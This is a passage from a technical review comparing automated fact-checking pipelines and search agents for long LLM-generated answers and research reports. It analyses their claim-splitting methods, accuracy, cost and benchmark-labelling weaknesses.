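Hu, Long and Wang use a rule between these extremes. Their verifiers score each claim from 0 to 1, and the pipeline approves the text if the harmonic mean of the scores is above 0.5. The harmonic mean gives low scores extra weight, but enough high scores can still outweigh a low one. If one false claim scores 0.05 and every true claim scores 0.95, the pipeline rejects a text with ten claims but approves one with 21. The Copilot answers in their study averaged 352 tokens, and an answer counted as unsupported if annotators had refuted even one claim. At that length, the rule could approve an answer even if the verifiers correctly gave its only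 false claim a low score.

### Fitting the size of a claim to the verifier

Other researchers take splitting as given and look for the claim size that suits the verifier. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measure size as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in a claim, so a claim with four facts has size 2. They found that verifiers were most confident at different sizes. With retrieved passages, Llama 3 8B was most confident with one fact per claim, while a T5 model trained for fact-checking was most confident with four.

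Dynamic decomposition trains a small program to decide whether to split a claim in two. After each split, the program receives a reward equal to the change in the verifier's confidence, which is the gap between the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". The program then decides whether to split the new pieces, and it stops when it leaves every piece whole. The reward requires no labels for the new claims, and confidence usually rose and fell with accuracy in the paper's tests.

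Lu and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 0.12 over four fixed splitters, but only for claims from PerplexityAI's biographies. The results for claims from ChatGPT's biographies were very different. The table shows accuracy on claims with four facts when the verifier used retrieved passages.

| Source of the claims | Dynamic decomposition | Four fixed splitters |
|---|---|---|
| PerplexityAI | 66.4% | 40.6% to 60.1% |
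| ChatGPT | 65.2% | 80.9% to 88.7% |

On the ChatGPT claims, the verifier's confidence was highest and its accuracy lowest with dynamic decomposition. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that confidence can rise without a real improvement, which they attribute to the verifier's limitations.

The mix of true and false claims in each set may also explain the contrast. When the verifier worked from examples instead of retrieved passages, all four fixed splitters scored exactly 83.5% on the ChatGPT claims, and three of them scored 39.2% on the PerplexityAI claims. These identical scores suggest that the verifier rejected every claim, and that 83.5% of the ChatGPT claims and 39.2% of the PerplexityAI claims were false. If so, a method that led to fewer rejections would gain accuracy on the PerplexityAI claims and lose it on the ChatGPT claims, even if it was no better at telling true claims from false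 ones.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* trains the splitter, a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters. In one model call, the splitter finds the verifiable part of a sentence, restores missing context, notes relations such as cause or time, and writes the claims. It is trained first on about 13,700 examples written by a much larger Llama model, then with reinforcement learning on sentences from biographies. The reward gives equal weight to correct formatting, meeting a checklist for good claims, and leading the verifier to the right answer.

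The verifier's part of the reward is

$$r = 1 - (\bar{p} - \ell)^2$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the verifier gives to the claims, and $\ell$ is 1 if the original sentence is supported and 0 if it isn't. If two claims receive probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, their geometric mean is 0.6, and the reward is 0.84 for a supported sentence and 0.64 for an unsupported one. Unlike the reward in dynamic decomposition, this one depends on whether the verdict is correct, so the splitter gains nothing by making the verifier confidently wrong.

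The table shows averages over six tests.

| Splitter | Claims per input | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 (published) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 22.9 | 64.3% | 65.5 |
| Dynamic decomposition | 1.7 | 64.7% | 65.9 |
| VeriScore | 8.3 | 69.6% | 69.8 |
| Same instructions, no training | 7.8 | 68.5% | 69.2 |
| Same instructions, Llama 405B, no training | 8.7 | 70.5% | 71.1 |
| Distill and Align | 8.1 | 71.4% | 71.8 |

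The trained splitter did slightly better on average than a model 50 times its size. A version rewarded only for correct formatting and the verifier's result did less well. It wrote fewer, larger claims, and its F1 on ChatGPT answers about general knowledge fell from 68.6 before training to 64.9. A splitter can apparently overfit to its verifier on one kind of text.

Balanced accuracy is safer to compare than macro-F1, because one published macro-F1 score appears to be mislabelled. Dynamic decomposition has a reported macro-F1 of 67.6 on long Copilot answers, but the pipeline recognised only 8% of the unsupported answers. At that recall, F1 for unsupported answers can't exceed 15, and the average for the two classes can't exceed 56. The published figure is probably F1 for supported answers alone.

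None of the splitters in the table worked well on the Copilot answers, where balanced accuracy ranged from 50% to 56%. Dynamic decomposition left these answers almost whole, and the pipeline approved nearly all of them. With Distill and Align, which split them more finely, the pipeline caught half of the unsupported answers but also rejected 39% of the supported ones, so finer splitting mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another.

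### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in the length of the text and the quality of the splits. Splitting can do little to improve accuracy when the claim is short and the document is good, which fits the results for GPT-4 in *MiniCheck* and the losses on Wikipedia claims. It can help more with a text of several sentences, provided that the splitter writes a few complete claims instead of many fragments. The strength of the verifier probably matters too, but the results for individual verifiers are too inconsistent to support a firm rule. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from how studies combine verdicts and whether they report F1 or balanced accuracy.

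None of these papers separates the benefit of more searches from the benefit of shorter claims. A fair test would split a long answer into claims to gather evidence, then give the same evidence to a verifier that reads the whole answer and one that reads each claim, and compare their accuracy. Dynamic decomposition and Distill and Align also don't compare their methods with unsplit text, so their results show which splitter works better, but not whether splitting helped.

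The verifiers in these experiments are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026. If newer models lose less accuracy as a text gets longer, splitting should help less when the goal is a single overall verdict. Even then, they might not be able to locate every error in a long answer without splitting it, which these tests didn't measure.

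## Can fewer steps or a search agent do better?

Designers have changed the fixed sequence of stages in two ways. Some merge stages, which saves time and leaves fewer points where a pipeline can lose context. JointCQ, which writes claims and queries in one pass, is a modest example. Others let a model decide what to search for next and when it has enough evidence, which usually costs more.

### One model for claims and verdicts

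VeriFastScore (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) merges far more of the pipeline than JointCQ does. It builds on VeriScore, which takes 14 model calls to extract 23 claims from a typical 14-sentence answer, then 23 web searches and 23 more model calls to reach the verdicts. VeriFastScore instead uses each of the 14 sentences as a search query and pools all the snippets, about 4,000 tokens in total. In a single call, a model with 8 billion parameters then reads the answer and the evidence, lists the claims, and labels each "supported" or "unsupported".

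Sentences such as "Eight years later she received a second one, in Physics" make poor search queries if claims haven't been extracted first, because they don't name the person or the prize. Pooling search results across sentences can make up for this. A search for the previous sentence, about Marie Curie's 1903 prize, would probably also return pages that mention her second prize, in Chemistry. For about 60% of claims, the sentence searches found at least one of the web pages that VeriScore had found by searching for the claim itself.

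Rajendhran and colleagues trained the model on about 8,900 answers that VeriScore had already checked, so it learned to imitate VeriScore, including its mistakes. Without this training, GPT-4o couldn't do the job even when given three worked examples. It found no claims in 29% of the answers, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with VeriScore's.

VeriFastScore's scores had a correlation with VeriScore's of 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for the averages of a dozen language models. The two agreed less on individual claims. Of the claims that VeriScore extracted, VeriFastScore gave the same label to 66%, gave a different label to 17.6% and missed 15%. When both found a claim, they disagreed about a fifth of the time. VeriFastScore may be good enough for ranking models, but it is a weak basis for deciding which statements to correct.

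VeriScore isn't always right when it disagrees with VeriFastScore. One answer stated that navigating a rainforest is challenging because unpredictable weather can lead to sudden rainstorms. VeriScore extracted the claim that navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms, and labelled it unsupported. VeriFastScore correctly attributed the rainstorms to the weather and labelled the claim supported.

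The first author also checked 401 of VeriFastScore's claims, from 21 answers, by hand. None of the claims was invented, and 8.5% of the labels were wrong. In about three quarters of these errors, the model marked a claim as supported when the evidence didn't support it, often because a snippet was on the same topic or about a similar name. The model also missed claims in 29% of the answers, which is more worrying. In half of these, it extracted claims only from the last few sentences, so an error near the start would go unchecked. The true rate of this problem is very uncertain because it occurred in only about three answers.

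Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, but the average times they give, 23.0 seconds per answer for VeriFastScore and 104.4 for VeriScore, imply a factor of about 4.5. VeriFastScore runs on its own specially trained model, which may explain part of the gain. Searching now takes more than half of VeriFastScore's total time, so speeding up the model further could save less than half.

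VeriFastScore's verdicts are harder to inspect than VeriScore's. VeriScore keeps separate search results for each claim, so a reader can see the evidence the verifier was given. VeriFastScore returns each claim with a label, but without an explanation or a link to the snippet behind it. Rajendhran and colleagues also tried merging all the steps in a version that outputs only a score for the answer. They abandoned it because it gave the right score for 75% of the training answers but only 45% of the test answers.

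### Skipping the search when the model is confident

Wan and colleagues' system, FaStFact, keeps the usual stages but runs them less often. It extracts claims from chunks of many sentences, or from the whole answer. In their tests, chunks of at least 28 sentences produced the number of claims closest to what human annotators wanted. Larger chunks therefore saved model calls without making the number of claims less accurate.

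The model labels each claim from memory while extracting the claims. The label can be definite ("supported", "non-supported" or "irrelevant") or tentative ("likely supported", "likely non-supported" or "unsure"). FaStFact accepts a definite label without searching if the model assigned it a probability above a set threshold. It searches the web for all other claims. Between 58% and 78% of claims skipped the search, depending on which model had written the answers.

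Wan and colleagues compared FaStFact with older pipelines on 400 long answers, using the same language model in each. The scores in the table are a variant of F1@K that takes $K$ from the number of claims annotators counted in each answer. The annotators' own verdicts gave a score of 0.792.

| Pipeline | Tokens per answer | Score | Average difference from the annotators' number of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
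| FaStFact | 5,615 | 0.780 | 3.4 |
| VeriScore | 22,848 | 0.899 | 7.3 |
| SAFE | 49,622 | 0.960 | 14.3 |
| FacTool | 4,480 | 0.987 | 9.1 |

FaStFact used a quarter of VeriScore's tokens and came much closer to the human score. FacTool used even fewer tokens, but its score was the furthest from the human one. The size of FaStFact's saving is uncertain, because the paper's detailed results list averages of 15,000 to 30,000 tokens for answers by the same four models, perhaps with different settings. At that level, FaStFact would use about as many tokens as VeriScore.

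FaStFact's average score is close to the human one partly because its errors happen to cancel. It scored the biographies too high (0.677, against 0.522 from people) and the answers from HelloBench, a collection of open-ended writing tasks, too low (0.774 against 0.889). Across the five kinds of text in the test, the typical gap was about 0.07, compared with 0.01 for the overall average. The annotators also worked by correcting FaStFact's own claims and labels. People tend to leave a plausible draft alone, so this procedure favours FaStFact over pipelines whose claims the annotators never saw.

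### Errors that the checker shares with the writer

When FaStFact skips the search, it has the same weakness as self-review. If the checker is confident that both of Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes were in Physics, FaStFact won't run the search that could correct it. The threshold sends only low-confidence claims to search, so it may miss widely repeated mistakes.

The danger is greatest when the checker and the writer are the same model or were trained on similar text. Facts that changed after training are also a risk. For example, a model whose training data lists Alex Chriss as chief executive of PayPal may not check whether he has been replaced.

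This effect is most likely to appear in the biographies, since models often invent details about little-known people. FaStFact did overrate the biographies, and its labels matched the annotators' on whether a claim was supported for 87.5% of biography claims, compared with 92.9% of claims overall. But FaStFact also searched for evidence on many of the biography claims, so some of the wrong approvals may have come from misreading that evidence. Comparing the error rates of skipped and searched claims would show whether skipping the search made errors more likely.

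A pipeline could take two precautions with little extra work. It could use a checker from a different developer than the model that wrote the text, although models from different developers still share many sources. It could also search for evidence on a random sample of the claims it would otherwise label without searching. If searching overturned 5% of the sampled labels, the user could estimate that about 5% of the remaining labels were wrong.

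### Letting a model choose the next search

The second direction gives the model more control over the search. In SAFE, the model already refines its queries based on earlier results, but the stages otherwise run in a fixed order. HaluAgent (2024) lets a small open model choose among several checking tools. When Xu and colleagues tested it, it did well on English answers, but its accuracy fell significantly on one of two Chinese datasets.

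FIRE (2025) checks one claim at a time, as Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues explain in *DeepFact* (2026). At each step, the model gives a verdict if it is confident and otherwise writes another search query, so it searches more for hard claims than for easy ones. This stopping rule has the same weakness as FaStFact's shortcut, because a model that is confident but wrong will stop too early.

Huang and colleagues built a more thorough agent, DeepFact-Eval, for *deep research reports*. These are long, technical reports that an AI agent writes after searching the web, and one report can contain hundreds of claims. DeepFact-Eval checks a sentence as follows:

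1. It reads the whole report to establish what the sentence means in context.
2. It writes up to five varied queries, intended to find as many relevant documents as possible.
3. It retrieves documents through Google, and a smaller model summarizes them.
4. It asks follow-up questions about each document to find details that the summary left out.
5. It decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, it can go back to the second step once. It then gives a verdict with written reasons.

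The fourth step deals with details missing from a summary, which better queries can't recover. The summary of a biography might mention that Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes but not in which fields. Using the document to answer "What was her 1911 prize for?" would recover the missing detail.

### How the agent compares with fixed pipelines

Huang and colleagues tested the checkers on 621 sentences from 15 reports in fields such as public health and control theory. Every checker ran on GPT-4.1, except that DeepFact-Eval used the smaller GPT-4.1 mini for its summaries, so the differences in results aren't due to a newer model. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall and rounded to the nearest five.

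| Checker | Accuracy | Supported sentences wrongly rejected, of about 380 | Unsupported sentences caught, of about 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 240 | 185 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 185 | 150 |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 225 | 195 |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 160 | 140 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 5 | 55 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten sentences at a time | 76.3% | 40 | 135 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 45 | 185 |

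DeepFact-Eval was far more accurate than the four older systems, which all scored slightly below the roughly 61% that a checker would get by labelling every sentence "supported". But VeriScore and SAFE caught as many unsupported sentences as DeepFact-Eval did. The agent was more accurate than these two only because it raised fewer false alarms. It wrongly rejected about 45 supported sentences, while they rejected more than 200.

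Huang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the older systems' reliance on snippets, because support for a scientific statement is often spread across a paper.

The scoring rule probably contributed as well. The four older systems judge atomic facts, and the test failed a sentence if any one of its facts failed, which multiplies false alarms. DeepFact-Eval avoids this by giving one verdict for the whole sentence. A fairer test would give the older systems full documents, or let them judge each sentence as a whole.

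Repeated searching isn't enough. Huang and colleagues adapted GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, for checking, and it approved nearly everything, apparently because it accepted documents on the right topic as support. A larger search budget raised its cost from $0.18 to $0.28 per sentence and lowered its accuracy to 68.3%. DeepFact-Eval did better, possibly because it asks detailed questions about each document, but the two agents differ in other ways, and no experiment removed only those questions.

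Changing the model inside DeepFact-Eval also made a large difference. Accuracy was 87.2% with GPT-5, 81.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.5% with the open model Qwen3-32B. Even with Qwen, the agent beat every competing method running on GPT-4.1, which is good evidence that its design matters. But comparing an old pipeline on an old model with a new agent on a new one would be misleading, since changing the model alone moved accuracy by about 15 points.

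### Labels that the agent helped to write

The benchmark's labels may favour DeepFact-Eval. Huang and colleagues first asked doctoral students to label sentences from reports on questions in their own specialities. To measure the students' accuracy, they hid 143 sentences with known answers among the others. They made most of these by inserting an error into a real sentence. The students labelled only 60.8% of the hidden sentences correctly.

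The students then reviewed their labels in three rounds. In each round, an agent gave its verdict and reasons, and the student could change a label if the agent's case was stronger. The first agent was SmolAgents, a general-purpose system, and the other two were versions of DeepFact-Eval running on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Accuracy on the hidden sentences rose to 80.4%, then 85.3% and finally 90.9%.

The final labels are probably much better than the first ones, but DeepFact-Eval had two chances to argue for its verdicts before being scored against those labels, while VeriScore, SAFE and FIRE had none. If a student wrongly accepted one of the agent's arguments, that error counts in the agent's favour. The hidden sentences don't have this problem because their answers were fixed in advance. No rival beat DeepFact-Eval on those either, so its lead is probably real, though 15 reports are too few to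 measure it precisely. Its advantage over GPT-Researcher was 14.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.4 to 23.3.

On older benchmarks, whose labels it had not influenced, DeepFact-Eval matched 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, and 82% in Factcheck-Bench. It matched only 55% in ExpertQA, which contains answers to experts' questions. Huang and colleagues argue that many of the mismatches come from errors in the benchmarks. For example, SciFact counts it as true that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, but its evidence covers only common variants of the gene, and a rare variant does appear to raise the risk.

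The researchers reviewed the cases where the agent and the SciFact benchmark disagreed, and they estimate the agent's true accuracy at 94.7%. That estimate is probably too high, because reviewing only disagreements can show that answers marked wrong were right, but it can't uncover cases where the agent and the benchmark were both wrong.

### Checking only the key statements

An agent can also choose which statements to check. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a report into parts and gives each part to an agent running on GPT-5-mini. The agent picks out statements about things like numbers, events and dates, searches for evidence, and labels each statement right, wrong or unknown. It can take up to 30 turns per part. Its instructions are to focus on the core claims that public sources could confirm, rather than verify every sentence.

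This saves work on minor details but leaves the rest of the report unchecked, and the agent's choices affect the score. Wang and colleagues used the agent to compare reports from nine commercial systems. The share of checked statements that were right ranged from 58.9% for Perplexity to 82.3% for Manus. For all nine systems, the agent labelled more statements unknown than wrong.

The agent didn't check all the reports equally closely. Its counts work out to 4.6 statements checked per thousand characters in DeepSeek's short reports and 1.1 in OpenAI's, which were more than seven times as long. This may be because long reports contain more analysis and fewer checkable facts. But if the agent becomes more selective as reports get longer, DeepSeek's percentage is based on a nearly complete check, and OpenAI's on a sample of its best-documented statements.

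Four experts labelled 80 of the statements, and the agent agreed with them on 73%. Wang and colleagues then had a human expert, assisted by GPT-5.2, reconsider 20 disagreements, and the expert judged the agent right in 70% of them. As with DeepFact-Eval, they reviewed only the disagreements. The test also covers only statements the agent chose to check, so it doesn't estimate how many errors the agent left unchecked. It doesn't compare the agent with a fixed pipeline either.

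DeepFact-Eval avoids the selection problem because the user decides which sentences it judges. It also reads the whole report, while the DeepResearchEval agent sees one part and the original research task. If only an earlier part defines an abbreviation or states a condition, that agent could misread the statement it is checking.

### What the designs cost and what a reader can inspect

The table estimates the work needed to check the typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims. The FaStFact figures assume that it extracts claims in one pass and skips the search for 70% of them, and the SAFE figures assume five queries per claim. The published times and costs come from different tests, so only the token counts are directly comparable.

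| Design | Web searches | Model calls | Published time or cost | Text seen when judging | What a reader can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 115 | 198 | 49,622 tokens | One claim | Each claim's queries, snippets and verdict |
| FacTool | 46 | 47 | 4,480 tokens | One claim | The same, with an explanation |
| VeriScore | 23 | 37 | 22,848 tokens; 104 seconds | One claim | Each claim's snippets and verdict |
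| FaStFact | About 7 | About 8 | 5,615 tokens | The chunk if it skips the search, otherwise one claim | Evidence only for claims it searched for |
| VeriFastScore | 14 | 1 | 23 seconds | The whole answer | Claims and labels, with pooled snippets |
| DeepFact-Eval | Up to 140 | Several for each sentence | $1.16 per sentence | The whole text | Written reasons based on the documents |
| DeepResearchEval | Chosen by the agent | Up to 30 turns per part | – | One part and the task | Sources, excerpts and reasons for the chosen statements |

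DeepFact-Eval would cost about $16 for this answer and $232 for a report with 200 sentences to check. Checking related sentences in groups of ten lowers the cost to $0.21 per sentence, or $42 for the report, because the sentences share searches and documents. Huang and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minor, but almost all of it comes from missed errors. By the same calculation as before, the grouped version approves about 105 of the 240 unsupported sentences, compared with 55 when the agent checks each sentence separately.

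The agents' written reasons are useful to a reviewer who has time to read them. In the first round with SmolAgents, students corrected their label in 32 of the 40 cases where they had mislabelled a hidden sentence and the agent was right. They kept their label in 19 of the 23 cases where they were right and the agent was wrong. Some of the corrections may have come from taking a second look, since no group reviewed its labels without an agent's help.

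An agent's work is harder to repeat than a fixed pipeline's. Each search result can change the next query, so a small difference in an early search can send the agent to different documents. To make tests of research agents repeatable, *DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives each task a fixed collection of pages.

Running VeriScore first and sending only the sentences it rejects to DeepFact-Eval would save little work on these research reports. VeriScore rejected about 425 of the 621 sentences, so the agent would still have to check about two thirds of them. It would also never check the roughly 55 unsupported sentences that VeriScore approved. The arrangement makes more sense for ordinary answers, where a fixed pipeline can confirm most of the true claims by itself.
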